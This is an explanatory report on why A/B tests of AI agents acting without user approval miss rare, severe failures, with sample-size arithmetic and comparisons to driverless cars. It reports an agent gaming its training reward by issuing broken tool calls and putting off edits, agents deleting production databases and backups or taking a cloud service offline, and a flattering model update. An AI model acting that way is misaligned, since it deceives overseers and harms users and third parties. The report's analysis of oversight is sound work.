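# Why online controlled experiments underweight rare, severe failures of autonomous actions

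## What an A/B test is and how it decides what an AI agent may do unasked

In an A/B test, or online controlled experiment, a company randomly assigns users of a product to different versions of it and compares the outcomes. It works like a randomised trial in medicine, but software makes it easy enough to use on almost any change. Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer report in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters* (2022) that larger companies start over 100 experimental treatments every business day. The change being tested may be the colour of a button or, more recently, the behaviour of an AI model.

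Many AI assistants have become agents, which are systems built around a language model that can take steps in other software, such as sending an email or deleting a file. Someone has to decide which of those steps an agent may take without asking first. An A/B test informs that decision by measuring the average experience of many users over days or weeks. But an agent's worst mistakes affect very few users and can cost enormous sums, so it matters how the averages are calculated and how large a difference must be for a company to notice it.

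### From random assignment to a launch

The simplest test has two groups, or arms: the control arm keeps the old version and the treatment arm gets the new one. Software assigns each user to an arm at random. If users chose for themselves, the most enthusiastic might pick the new version and make it look good. Under random assignment, the season, a competitor's price cut and the company's other launches affect both arms alike. According to *A Dirty Dozen* (Dmitriev, Gupta and colleagues, 2017), a paper on experiments at Microsoft, the method is popular mainly because a difference between the arms, once analysts have allowed for chance, must come from the new version. Analysts also check that the assignment worked, because a clearly uneven result from a planned 50/50 split usually means that an error has made the results worthless.

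The company then computes a number, called a metric, from each user's activity, such as money spent or days active. The analyst averages the metric within each arm and subtracts one mean from the other to estimate the average treatment effect, which is the difference between the mean outcomes that the two versions would produce across all users. Teams at Microsoft compute hundreds of metrics per test, according to Dmitriev and colleagues, but use only a handful to decide whether to launch. Ideally, a team bases that decision mainly on a single "overall evaluation criterion", which must be able to change during a short experiment and still indicate long-term value.

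The website GuessTheTest published a 35-day comparison of two landing pages, which Kohavi and colleagues use as a cautionary tale. Of the 82 visitors who saw the old page, 3 (3.7%) "converted", meaning they did what the site's owner hoped for. Of the 75 who saw the new page, 12 (16.0%) converted, a difference of 12.3 percentage points.

A different 157 visitors would have produced a different figure. The standard error measures how much the difference would typically vary if the company repeated the test many times. For two arms of n users each, and a metric whose standard deviation (its spread from user to user) is σ, the standard error of the difference is σ√(2/n). Quadrupling n halves the standard error, and doubling σ doubles it. In the landing-page test, the standard error is about 4.7 points, so the observed difference is about 2.6 standard errors from zero.

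The analyst uses that ratio to calculate the p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the new version had no effect and the other assumptions of the calculation held. Here it is 0.009. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as statistically significant, which for large samples means a difference of more than 1.96 standard errors in either direction.

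The chance that a significant result is a fluke depends partly on how often new ideas work. A p-value of 0.05 therefore doesn't mean that this chance is 5%, though people regularly read it that way, including writers of textbooks on A/B testing. Kohavi and colleagues cite a success rate of 8% for Airbnb's search team. At that rate, 80 out of 1,000 ideas are real improvements, and tests that catch four in five of them find 64. The other 920 ideas do nothing, but 2.5% of them, or 23, will show a significant improvement by luck, and another 2.5% will show a significant decline. So 23 of the 87 apparent winners, or 26%, are false.

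The "four in five" in that calculation is the test's statistical power, the probability that it detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. The industry standard is 80%. A test reaches that power when the true effect is about 2.8 standard errors. The significance threshold is at 1.96 standard errors, and the true effect has to be another 0.84 above it for 80% of the estimates, which scatter around the true effect, to land beyond the threshold. The same test can have ample power for a 10% change in sales and hardly any for a 1% change, or for a change in something that happens to one user in many thousands.

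The landing-page test had only about 3% power to detect a 10% relative improvement, which is already a lot to expect from one change. Kohavi and colleagues therefore distrust its headline result, a 337% rise, despite the low p-value. When power is this low, only greatly exaggerated estimates can reach statistical significance. More often, a low-powered test misses a real effect, whether it is a benefit or a harm.

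Companies check for harm with guardrail metrics, such as crashes or complaints, which a launch is not supposed to worsen. Dmitriev and colleagues write that page load time is usually a guardrail on Microsoft's websites. Nearly every new feature slows the page slightly, which the teams accept, but they generally do not allow a large slowdown. The usual rule is to launch the new version if the main metric improves significantly and no guardrail gets significantly worse. A launch therefore requires evidence of a benefit but not evidence that harm is absent.

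### Drafting an email and sending it

One AI assistant may draft an email for the user to send, while another sends it itself. Both may run on the same model and write the same words to the same wrong address. The user can catch the mistake in the draft before sending it, but when the assistant sends the email, the recipient has it before the user can check the address.

An autonomous action is a step that an AI takes without a person approving that step, and that has effects outside the conversation. Sending a reply the user hasn't read is an autonomous action even if the user asked for a reply, because nobody approved that particular message. Drafting a message is not, nor is sending one the user has just read and approved.

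An agent's maker largely decides how often it stops to ask its user. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay that sorts agents by the role left to the user, defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement. At its two highest levels, the user is an approver and an observer, respectively. The essay treats autonomy as a design decision separate from capability, so a designer can make a very capable agent consult its user before each action or let a weak one run unsupervised. A company can therefore run an A/B test in which both arms have the same model and tools and differ only in whether the agent asks.

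Products already differ in what they let an AI agent do unasked, and their settings change over time. In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and uses other applications for the user. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the company trained the model to ask for confirmation before finalising actions that affect the world, such as a purchase or an email. For a long time, Anthropic's assistant Claude could search a Gmail inbox but not send email from it. 9to5Google's *Claude can now send emails in Gmail, even without your approval* reported the change. According to Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors*, Claude by default asks before sending each email, except in Auto mode, where it can send unasked unless an automated check flags the action as risky. Anthropic warns that the check can miss risky actions.

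Auto mode, previously optional, became the default for new sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, on most individual and team plans in August 2026. According to an October update to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the change also extends to most Claude apps.

Most mistakes an agent makes when acting unasked are only a nuisance. When OpenAI set the rules for Operator, an earlier browsing agent, it sorted actions by how much harm they could do and how easily someone could reverse it. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* gives the example of buying the wrong pair of shoes, which annoys the user. Anthropic has scored the harm done by coding agents on a scale from 0 to 10. Overwriting a scratch file, which the user can undo, scores 0. Deleting rows from a live service's production database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores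 10.

Both companies thus consider how large the loss is and whether anyone can repair it. A severe failure is an autonomous action whose loss is far larger than the ordinary gain from a task and is hard or impossible to reverse. Buying the wrong shoes meets neither condition. Emailing a client's confidential file to the opposing side in a lawsuit is a severe failure, even though it takes the agent no more steps than sending a harmless email.

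### How AI companies use the tests

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company tests a candidate model for ChatGPT. The model first goes through evaluations on prepared datasets, hands-on trials by expert staff, and safety checks. OpenAI then runs an A/B test with a small number of users and looks at aggregate metrics, including thumbs up and thumbs down ratings, preferences between two answers shown side by side, and usage patterns.

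People make the final launch decision, but good A/B test results weigh heavily in it. In April 2025, OpenAI gave such results more weight than the misgivings of some expert testers and released a GPT-4o update that flattered users. It withdrew the update within days. OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems even when the A/B metrics look good.

In September 2025, OpenAI announced that it was acquiring Statsig, whose software runs A/B tests and turns features on or off for chosen groups of users. According to OpenAI's *Vijaye Raji to become CTO of Applications with acquisition of Statsig* (2025), the platform already played a central role in how OpenAI shipped its products. Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI Buys Statsig for $1.1B, Names Raji CTO of Applications*, gives the price as $1.1 billion in stock. The deal still needed regulatory approval when it was announced,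 but it has since gone through. A later job advertisement, OpenAI's *Engineering Manager, Core Experimentation*, describes a Statsig team within OpenAI and a platform on its way to becoming the company-wide standard. The teams behind ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex use it, as does the team that measures models.

*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports an A/B test of a new version of Composer, the coding model that Cursor makes for the agent in its AI code editor. The agent's edits persisted in the user's code 2.28% more, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. These are sensible measures of ordinary use, but they would hardly change if the agent wiped one customer's database.

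A metric can push an agent towards acting or away from it, depending on what the metric counts. Cursor also trains Composer on signals from its users, and part of the reward in that training depended on the edits the model made. Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it could not be penalized for code it had not written. Jackson and colleagues write that the rate of editing would have collapsed if they had not noticed and changed the reward.

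These accounts also don't include a test that varied the approval requirement itself. The evidence Anthropic published for making Auto mode the default consists of simulated attacks, a controlled study with paid testers, and an analysis of real sessions, which is arguably better evidence for this purpose than an A/B test on customers. But the public record shows that leading AI companies test changes to models and agents on their users, and judge them largely by averages of everyday behaviour. They could easily test an approval prompt the same way, by switching it off for half the users.

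### The confirmation example

No company has published such a test along with the losses that resulted, so this report uses an invented one, called the confirmation example. An assistant handles email and files for its users. In the control arm, "ask", it seeks approval before every step with outside effects. In the treatment arm, "act", it takes those steps without asking. The test lasts two weeks.

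Acting without asking is worth an average of $1 per user over the two weeks, mostly in time saved. The ordinary value that users get from the assistant has a standard deviation of $20. Acting without asking also raises the number of users who suffer a severe failure from 1 to 2 per 100,000. The rate in the ask arm is above zero because the agent sometimes fails to ask and people sometimes approve things they should not. The example counts losses from steps the user approved, although those steps are not strictly autonomous. Each severe failure costs $200,000, whoever pays.

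| | Ask arm | Act arm | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary value per user, relative to the ask arm | $0 | $1 | +$1 |
| Severe failures per 100,000 users | 1 | 2 | +1 |
| Expected loss per user from severe failures | $2 | $4 | +$2 |
| Net value per user | −$2 | −$3 | −$1 |

The act version causes one additional severe failure per 100,000 users. At $200,000 per failure, the extra loss is $2 per user, which turns the $1 gain into a true net loss of $1 per user. If the company launched the act version to ten million people, they would gain $10 million in convenience over two weeks and lose $20 million through 100 additional severe failures.

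The figures in this example were chosen, and which version is better depends on them. If a severe failure cost $100,000, the two versions would be equally good, and at $50,000 acting would be better by 50 cents a user. The example therefore shows one situation in which agents ought to ask, and isn't evidence that they ought to ask in general. Even in this situation, 99,998 out of every 100,000 people in the act arm would never have a reason to think the agent should have asked.

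A company that cared only about average dollars per user would keep the approval step if it somehow knew all the numbers in the table, so the example also doesn't depend on a special aversion to disasters.

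## The argument that A/B tests favour added autonomy

A company that ran the confirmation example as a real A/B test would not have the whole table to look at. It would have a good estimate of the $1 gain in ordinary value and, most likely, no severe failures to count in either arm. The argument that this is a general problem, and that it pushes companies towards autonomy, has four premises:

1. The gains from letting an AI act unasked are frequent, small and immediate, and the company's software logs them.
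2. The worst costs are rare and large, and they often arrive late or fall on people other than the user.
3. Teams launch changes on the strength of the effects they detect.
4. Teams treat an effect they have not detected as zero.

If these premises hold, a company that keeps testing small increases in autonomy will launch most of the convenient ones, including some whose expected value is negative.

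Suppose the company runs the confirmation example with 10,000 users in each arm. The standard error of the difference in ordinary value is about 28 cents, which gives the test about 94% power to detect the $1 gain. Over the same two weeks, the company should expect 0.1 severe failures in the ask arm and 0.2 in the act arm. In about 74% of such tests, neither arm would have a severe failure. The team would then see only the significant gain, and it would launch a change that loses $1 per user.

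More generally, let g be the everyday gain per user from acting unasked, and let h be the extra expected loss per user that the test misses. The true benefit is g − h, but the team bases its decision on g. It launches by mistake when g is large enough to detect but smaller than h. In the example, g is $1 and h is $2. If g were $3, the test would still overstate the benefit, but launching would be the right decision.

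The missed losses don't make a launch more likely by themselves. Two changes that each bring a $1 gain will pass the test equally often, even if one also causes $2 of undetected loss. But if changes that add more autonomy bring both larger gains and more severe failures, a team that picks the version with the largest measured gain would tend to pick the one with the largest missed loss. This link seems plausible, because removing ten approval prompts saves more time than removing one but also removes more chances to catch a mistake.

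### Gains that appear within days

Some of the clearest figures on everyday gains come from auto mode in Claude Code. Anthropic reports that among Team and Enterprise adopters, auto mode users ship about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a shared body of code). The figure does not come from a randomised test, so part of the difference may reflect who chose to switch the mode on.

At Microsoft, busy programmers were indeed quicker to adopt such tools. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, studied tens of thousands of engineers there in early 2026. Those who had been creating at least two pull requests a week had 34% higher odds of trying GitHub's Copilot CLI, one of the two agents on offer, than those who had created none. They estimate that adopters of either agent merged (added to the shared code) about 24% more pull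 requests than they would have otherwise. This is close to Anthropic's estimate, but it concerns having an agent at all, not having one that asks less, and it isn't from a randomised test either.

*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) gives another of Anthropic's figures: Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. Since auto mode exists to remove interruptions, this is close to a description of the feature. A team could also measure it on the first day of a test. The feature can still be valuable to users. An engineer at the self-driving company Nuro told Vorwerck about starting an agent at 10 p.m. and finding three pull requests in the morning.

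According to LeadDev's *New study suggests major productivity boost when using Cursor's coding agent* (2025), Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago compared 24 organisations that used Cursor with eight similar ones that did not. Organisations with Cursor's agent as their default merged 39% more pull requests. Sarkar also tracked reverts, in which developers undo a change they have already merged. The revert rate did not change significantly in the following six months, according to Research-Driven Engineering Leadership's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?* This is decent evidence that the agent wasn't filling the code with obvious mistakes. But the revert rate covers only mistakes that somebody noticed and could undo, which excludes most severe failures.

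The measured gain also depends heavily on which output a company measures. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They estimate that adopting three generations of AI tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, together led developers to record 180% more "commits" (bundles of saved changes) but only 30% more releases of finished software. Across four large app marketplaces, more new apps appeared, but total use did not rise. They attribute the shrinking gain to the human work, such as review, that is still needed to ship code once it is written. A two-week test is much more likely to measure something like commits than finished software that people want, so it may overstate g as well as miss h.

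Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, use the term "compliance bias" for the incentive to proceed when an agent lacks the information or permission to do so safely. They argue that companies commonly judge agents by the share of tasks completed and the number of turns taken, and that an agent that asks more questions will look worse on both, even if every question was necessary. They support this with reasoning, not company data. They do report that in benchmarks, the standard task sets on which developers compare agents, some graders give a web-browsing agent a zero whether it declines to act or leaks a user's credit card.

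### Tests that reward restraint

Some evidence counts against this argument. GitHub has run A/B tests on a feature of its Copilot assistant that suggests a programmer's next edit. Developers had complained that it made too many suggestions. GitHub's May model showed 18.8% fewer than its predecessor, and the share that developers accepted rose by 23.2%. The November model showed another 24.5% fewer, and the acceptance rate rose by 26.5%.

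If those are relative changes, as they appear to be, developers accepted about as many suggestions in total after the May launch as before it, and about 4.5% fewer after the November launch. A team judging the models by that total would have seen no improvement from either launch. GitHub tracked the rates at which developers accepted and hid suggestions, along with the delay, and the more restrained models did better. A suggestion isn't an autonomous action, because the programmer can ignore it. But an over-eager assistant annoys people many times a day, which an A/B test is good at detecting.

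Cursor's experience with Composer is a more direct counterexample. Cursor trains the model partly on its users' reactions, a method it calls real-time reinforcement learning. It releases a version of the model, collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from people's interactions with it, and converts their reactions into rewards. It then adjusts the model to make rewarded behaviour more likely and runs the new version through a set of evaluations. If the results are good, it releases that version and repeats the cycle, which takes about five hours.

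This process taught Composer to put off risky edits by asking questions. Jackson and colleagues describe a similar problem with tool calls, the commands a model issues to read a file or run a program. Cursor used to discard examples with invalid calls, so Composer learned to issue broken ones on tasks it was likely to fail. In both cases, the model shifted towards behaviour the reward left out. Composer was not penalised for code it had not written, so it could ask questions without penalty. If a company's data leaves out severe failures, acting autonomously likewise carries no penalty for them.

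Cursor's A/B metrics don't obviously favour action either. If an agent rushed into edits users didn't want, they would probably keep fewer of its edits and send more dissatisfied follow-ups.

People may also like being asked. In *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026), 48 participants supervised simulated agents that filled shopping carts, edited images and played a cooking game. In one condition, participants checked the work only at the end. In the other, the agent also paused for confirmation along the way, at points calculated to minimise total time. Thirty-nine participants (81%) preferred the pauses. With the pauses, tasks also took 13.54% less time, an average of 229 seconds instead of 265.

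Pausing saved time because participants could catch mistakes before they spread. A participant who found an error at the end had to search the history for the first wrong step, and the agent then had to redo everything from there. Pausing cut the time taken by about 29% when the error came early but increased it by 4.5% when the error came late. If a company had run this comparison as an A/B test, the version that asked more would have won.

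However, the simulated agents made an error in six of each participant's seven trials, and the model counted only lost time as harm. If stopping to ask takes c seconds and has a probability q of saving r seconds of rework, it saves time on average when q × r is greater than c. For example, if asking takes 10 seconds and rework takes 200, asking has to catch an error more than 5% of the time. As agents improve, q falls, and asking usually stops saving time. The remaining reason to ask is the rare mistake that does far more harm than 200 seconds of rework. So the better agents get at ordinary work, the less an A/B test will favour asking, even if asking is still worthwhile.

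### Costs that few users meet

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analyses 695 incidents from two public databases of AI failures. In one, a coding agent deleted a production database and its backups in about nine seconds. In another, Amazon's Kiro agent, assigned to fix a bug, took a cloud service offline in mainland China for about 13 hours, harming people who had never used the agent. Harm can also stay hidden at first. An agent from the app-building company Lovable wrote an access check that let in the people it should have blocked, and the flaw spread to more than 170 apps unnoticed.

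These cases show that autonomous actions can cause large, late and misdirected losses, but not how often they do. The databases contain only reported failures and don't count the tasks that went well, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from them. Wang and colleagues classed 242 of the incidents as high autonomy, but that group includes cases where a person was approving the agent's proposals, so it doesn't match the act arm of the confirmation example. They also found all twelve of their failure types at low autonomy. Keeping a person closely involved changes the form that failures take but doesn't eliminate any of the types.

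Some delayed harms are common. Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026), in *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, compared open-source projects that had adopted coding agents with similar projects that had not. The gains in speed faded, while warnings from code-checking tools stayed about 18% higher and the code's complexity about 35% higher. A short test would capture the gains in speed but miss the later difficulty of changing more complex code. Cursor's training has a similar limit, because Composer currently gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, so a loss that surfaces a month later has no effect on the reward.

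### What companies catch before launch

The argument applies only to failures too rare to noticeably change a metric, because A/B tests do lead teams to remove autonomy that fails often. Wang and colleagues recount how a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31. If an agent made a similar mistake with one user in 50, a test with 10,000 users per arm would include about 200 people with unwanted purchases. Refunds and complaints would rise, and the team would probably drop the change.

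Companies also act on bad results. According to Spotify's *What is Multi-Metric Decision Making?*, the company rolls back 42% of its experiments after a guardrail metric gets worse. Spotify's *Risk-Aware Product Decisions in A/B Tests with Multiple Metrics* describes a stricter launch rule than usual. A change must significantly improve at least one success metric, and every guardrail must pass a non-inferiority test, which must rule out harm larger than a margin fixed in advance. Spotify therefore doesn't treat undetected harm as zero, at least for the harms it measures. An agent's maker could copy the rule, but would also need a guardrail that responds to severe failures.

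Other rules allow more trade-offs. *AgentX* (2026) describes AI agents that run experiments on an industrial recommender system. There, a severe decline in a guardrail metric blocks a launch, while a moderate decline sends the change to human review, where a large enough gain can still get it approved. This is reasonable, since a company that blocked every change with a small downside would launch very little. But the reviewers would have no reason to discuss a harm that never triggered a guardrail.

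The strongest reply to the argument is that companies don't rely on A/B tests alone. Before making auto mode the default, Anthropic had its own staff and outside firms red-team it, or attack it to find weaknesses. Expert reviewers and red teams can look for severe failures without waiting for one to happen to a user in a test. If a company lets their findings stop a launch, good A/B results are no longer enough and the argument fails. But a company can override expert warnings because A/B results are good, as OpenAI did when it released the flattering GPT-4o update.

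Some customers add their own protections. Vorwerck reports that a platform manager at the healthcare company Garner Health has set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. An engineer at the software company Gusto goes back to checking each step by hand when working on production infrastructure. If most customers went back to approving their riskiest work themselves, a launch would cause fewer severe failures than if they all kept the default setting. But these are experienced engineers, and someone who uses an assistant to sort their email may never open the settings.

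### When asking carries the larger missed loss

The argument assumes that h is positive, meaning that the act arm has the larger undetected loss. The bias favours whichever arm has the larger undetected loss, and that could be the arm that asks.

An approval prompt protects users only if they read it. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those commands are probably harmless, but people reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they are evidently willing to refuse when they pay attention. Prompts can also lead people to abandon protection. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks, and Gusto adopted auto mode because tiresome prompts were pushing its engineers toward bypassing the checks. In Anthropic's own tests, auto mode stopped many more dangerous commands than human reviewers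 did. Auto mode still has an automated check, though, so these results don't show that an agent with no check would be safer than one that asks for approval.

Suppose the failure rates in the confirmation example were reversed, with 2 severe failures per 100,000 users in the ask arm and 1 in the act arm. Acting would then be worth $3 more per user than asking, and a test that missed the failures would measure a difference of about $1. The company would rightly launch the act version. But if users also enjoyed being asked, so that asking brought $1 more in everyday value per user than acting, the test would favour keeping the prompts. The company would keep them and lose $1 per user because of severe failures from actions that users had approved.

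## How many users it takes to detect a rise in a rare harm

In the confirmation example, a test with 10,000 users per arm will probably detect the $1 gain but usually won't contain any severe failures. An analyst can calculate in advance that detecting the failures too would take millions of users, and more if the losses varied as much as real losses probably do.

### The formula

During the test, a severe failure either happens to a user or it doesn't. Let p₁ be the probability that it happens to a user in the ask arm, p₂ the probability in the act arm, and n the number of users in each arm. The variance (the square of the standard deviation) of a yes-or-no outcome with probability p is p(1 − p), which is close to p when p is tiny. The difference between the two arms' observed failure rates therefore has a standard error of about √((p₁ + p₂)/n).

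A test has 80% power at the 5% significance level when the true difference is about 2.8 standard errors. Setting p₂ − p₁ equal to 2.8 standard errors, squaring both sides and solving for n gives:

n = 7.85 × (p₁ + p₂) / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 7.85 is the square of 2.8 before rounding. The same steps work for an average amount, such as dollars per user. If d is the true difference between the two means, and var₁ and var₂ are the variances of the amount in each arm, then:

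n = 7.85 × (var₁ + var₂) / d²

In the confirmation example, ordinary value has a standard deviation of $20, so its variance is 400 in each arm. Severe failures add far more variance, about 400,000 when the chance of losing $200,000 is 1 in 100,000 and twice that when the chance is 2 in 100,000.

| Effect to detect | True difference (act minus ask) | Users needed per arm |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary value | +$1 | 6,300 |
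| Rate of severe failures | +1 per 100,000 users | 2.4 million |
| Net value, including losses | −$1 | 9.4 million |

Detecting the harm takes about 375 times as many users as detecting the benefit. Detecting the net effect takes four times as many users as detecting the harm, because the $1 gain offsets half of the $2 loss, and detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many users.

With 2.4 million users per arm, a company should expect about 24 severe failures in the ask arm and 47 in the act arm. Detecting a doubling takes roughly those counts however rare the failure is, so a failure that is ten times rarer requires ten times as many users. The size of the increase matters even more. By the same formula, detecting a tenfold rise from 1 in 100,000 would take about 107,000 users per arm, while detecting a 10% rise would take 165 million.

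Large online companies often have a milder version of this problem. In *Variance and significance in large-scale online services*, Najmi explains how Google can have enormous amounts of data and still be short of information. Najmi measures this with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean. For women's heights it is 0.047, so a small sample is enough to estimate the average well. If 5% of visits to a news site result in a comment, the coefficient for whether a visit results in one is 4.36. For severe failures in the ask arm, it is about 316.

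### Where the normal approximation fails

The formula uses the normal approximation, which assumes that the estimated difference would follow a bell curve if the company repeated the test many times. The approximation needs a reasonable number of failures. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation study of driverless cars, uses it when the expected number is more than 30. The expected number in the test with 2.4 million users per arm is close enough to 30 for the formula to be a fair guide.

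A test with 50,000 users per arm is too small to detect the rise reliably. The company should expect an average of 0.5 severe failures in the ask arm and 1 in the act arm. The act arm will have more failures in about 47% of such tests, the same number in 35%, and fewer in 18%, making the more dangerous version look safer.

An analyst could use an exact test, which counts the possible outcomes instead of assuming a bell curve. If both versions were equally risky, each failure would be equally likely to occur in either arm. Five failures in one arm and none in the other would not be significant (p = 0.0625), but six against none would be (p = 0.031). With 50,000 users per arm, the chance of a result that lopsided against the act arm is about 0.04%.

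Companies tend to give a risky new version to fewer users, so the arms of an experiment often differ in size. *Beyond Normality* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that when the arms are unequal, a skewed metric makes false positives more likely in one direction than the other. It also finds that many online metrics need hundreds of millions of samples before the standard test is reliable.

When a metric includes rare disasters, a small treatment arm makes false approvals more likely. Suppose a company gives everyone the same ask version, but labels 1 million users the control arm and 10,000 the treatment arm. The control arm will have about ten severe failures, at an average cost of $2 per user. The treatment arm will have none about 90% of the time, and will then look $2 per user better. Under the standard test, the treatment would appear significantly better in roughly 85% of such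 trials, instead of the intended 2.5%.

### Losses that look small until the first disaster

Making the arms equal in size doesn't solve the underlying problem. The true expected loss is $4 per user, but in 82% of tests with 10,000 users in the act arm, none of those users has a severe failure and the average observed loss is $0. Each severe failure adds $20 to that average, so a test of this size can't produce an estimate close to $4.

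The estimated variance is too small for the same reason. When neither arm has a failure, the analyst sees only the ordinary variation and calculates a standard error of 28 cents for the difference in net value. The true standard error is nearly $11, so the analyst's wrong estimate of that difference looks far more precise than it is.

Real losses also vary in size, and their distribution may be heavy-tailed, meaning that a few extreme values account for much of the mean or the variance. A common model is the power law, in which the probability of a loss larger than x is proportional to 1/x^α. A smaller α means a heavier tail. The variance is infinite if α is 2 or less, and the mean is also infinite if α is 1 or less.

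Suppose severe failures still cost $200,000 on average but follow a power law with α = 1.5. The median failure then costs about $106,000, and 81% of failures cost less than the average, so even after several failures the company will usually underestimate their average cost. The variance is also infinite, so halving the typical error takes about eight times as many observations, rather than the four times needed when the variance is finite. The sample-size formula doesn't apply, because it would require an infinite number of users. The company's software would still report a sample size, because the variance of any actual sample is finite.

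Wang and Burke (2019), in *Measuring Average Treatment Effect from Heavy-tailed Data*, found this kind of tail in customer spending at eBay. The top 1% of buyers accounted for 28% of the money spent, and the estimated exponent was between 1 and 2. They then simulated a thousand tests in which both arms, each with 2 million customers, got the same treatment. The measured difference in spending had a standard deviation of 3.75%, so a real change would have to be about 7.5% to be distinguished from chance. eBay's product teams considered that impractical, and the company turned to methods such as capping, which reduces variance by limiting how much an extreme value can count.

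Real losses are finite, because nobody can lose more than everything, but that limit only helps if a test is large enough to include losses near it. The distribution of losses from AI agents isn't publicly known, so the exponent of 1.5 is only an illustration. But even shopping, a fairly tame activity, produced a tail heavy enough to cause trouble with 2 million people per arm.

### What driverless cars have and haven't shown

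Driverless cars are a good real example because the harms are rare but well recorded. In 2013, US drivers killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculate that if driverless cars had a death rate 20% lower, they would have to drive about 11 billion miles to demonstrate the improvement with 95% confidence and 80% power. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 518 years to cover that distance. If the improvement were 5%, the fleet would have to drive 215 billion miles.

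These figures are optimistic, as Kalra and Paddock point out. They assume the human death rate is known exactly, so only the driverless cars contribute uncertainty. They also rely on a test for a difference in only one direction, which lowers the 7.85 in the formula to about 6.2. Demonstrating a 20% improvement would take far fewer miles for more common harms, with 161 million needed for reported injuries and 65 million for reported crashes.

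Fleets have since grown much larger. According to Waymo, its robotaxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. In March, they were driving over 4 million miles a week. At that rate, the total would have passed 350 million by the end of November.

Waymo's data are enough to settle how its cars compare with human drivers for several kinds of crash. Its cars had 82% fewer crashes with any reported injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 82% fewer in which an airbag deployed. They had about 3 crashes with a serious injury or a death, 95% fewer than the 58 expected for human drivers. The comparison isn't randomised, and it relies on police records that miss many minor human crashes. But the differences are large, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*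 reports 81% fewer injury crashes over about 50 million driverless miles.

Individual cities are harder to judge. In Atlanta, Waymo had driven 8.6 million miles without a serious-injury crash, a 100% reduction from the human rate. But human drivers would be expected to have only about 1.9 such crashes over that distance, and a fleet no safer than human drivers would have none about 15% of the time. The same mileage is plenty for judging ordinary injuries, because human drivers would have had more than 50 injury crashes.

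Waymo says it doesn't yet have enough miles for a statistical test of deaths alone. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. Waymo has now driven about that far, but the calculation requires that there be no deaths, even in crashes that were someone else's fault. It also uses the national death rate, while Waymo compares its cars with human drivers on similar streets in the same cities.

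The sample-size formula fails when the expected number of deaths is too small for its normal approximation. If driverless cars reduced deaths by 80%, Kalra and Paddock's version of the formula would give a requirement of only about 177 million miles. That is too low, because even a fleet that killed nobody would need to drive the full 275 million.

In *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, Koopman estimated that Waymo would need about 20 years without a death to match the average human record, at the deployment rates of the time. At 4 million miles a week, 275 million miles takes about 16 months, so growth in deployment can make a rare harm measurable much sooner than a critic expects. The title of Zipper's (2026) *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* is still right about deaths, but it is hard to defend for injuries.

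In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a contributor to a system safety mailing list objects to Kalra and Paddock's whole approach because nobody starts out knowing nothing about a car. Engineers have already taken precautions and gathered evidence, so the contributor thinks it is more useful to ask how much the driving adds to that. This seems right, and it applies equally to an AI agent that has passed other checks. But the contributor also concedes that strong claims remain hard to prove, and a few million uneventful miles won't make up for weak earlier evidence.

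### Longer tests and larger arms

A company with 50,000 users per arm could keep running the experiment in the confirmation example until it had seen enough failures. If the risk stays the same every fortnight, this would take about 47 fortnights, or almost two years.

The company would also have to assume that the agent and its users stay much the same throughout. AI agents change too fast for that. Cursor, for example, can retrain and release Composer several times a day. Waymo has the same problem and mostly combines the miles from all its software versions, because separating them would reduce statistical power. Combining them is reasonable for estimating the overall effect of its cars, but a dangerous release can go unnoticed among many safe ones, so Waymo evaluates each new release separately before it goes on the road.

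Larger arms avoid the wait, and an assistant with many millions of users could run a test with 2.4 million in each arm. This is the best reply to the claim that A/B tests can't detect severe failures. If the company can count the failures, a test that size will probably detect a doubling from 1 to 2 per 100,000.

However, the test would include about 71 severe failures, with total losses of $14 million. About 24 of them, costing $4.7 million, would happen only because the company was testing the act version.

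Even the largest company will have too few users if the failures are rare enough. Suppose the base rate is 1 in 10 million instead of 1 in 100,000, but each failure costs $20 million. The expected loss per user and the harm from doubling the rate are the same as before, but the test now needs about 236 million users per arm.

Enlarging only the control arm is easier, since those users keep the old version, but it doesn't help much. Even if the company knew that arm's failure rate perfectly, it would still need about 1.6 million users in the act arm. Waymo's airbag data show the same limit. Once the human benchmark covers more than 100 million miles, adding billions more hardly narrows the uncertainty, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from Waymo's small number of crashes.

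### Counting near misses

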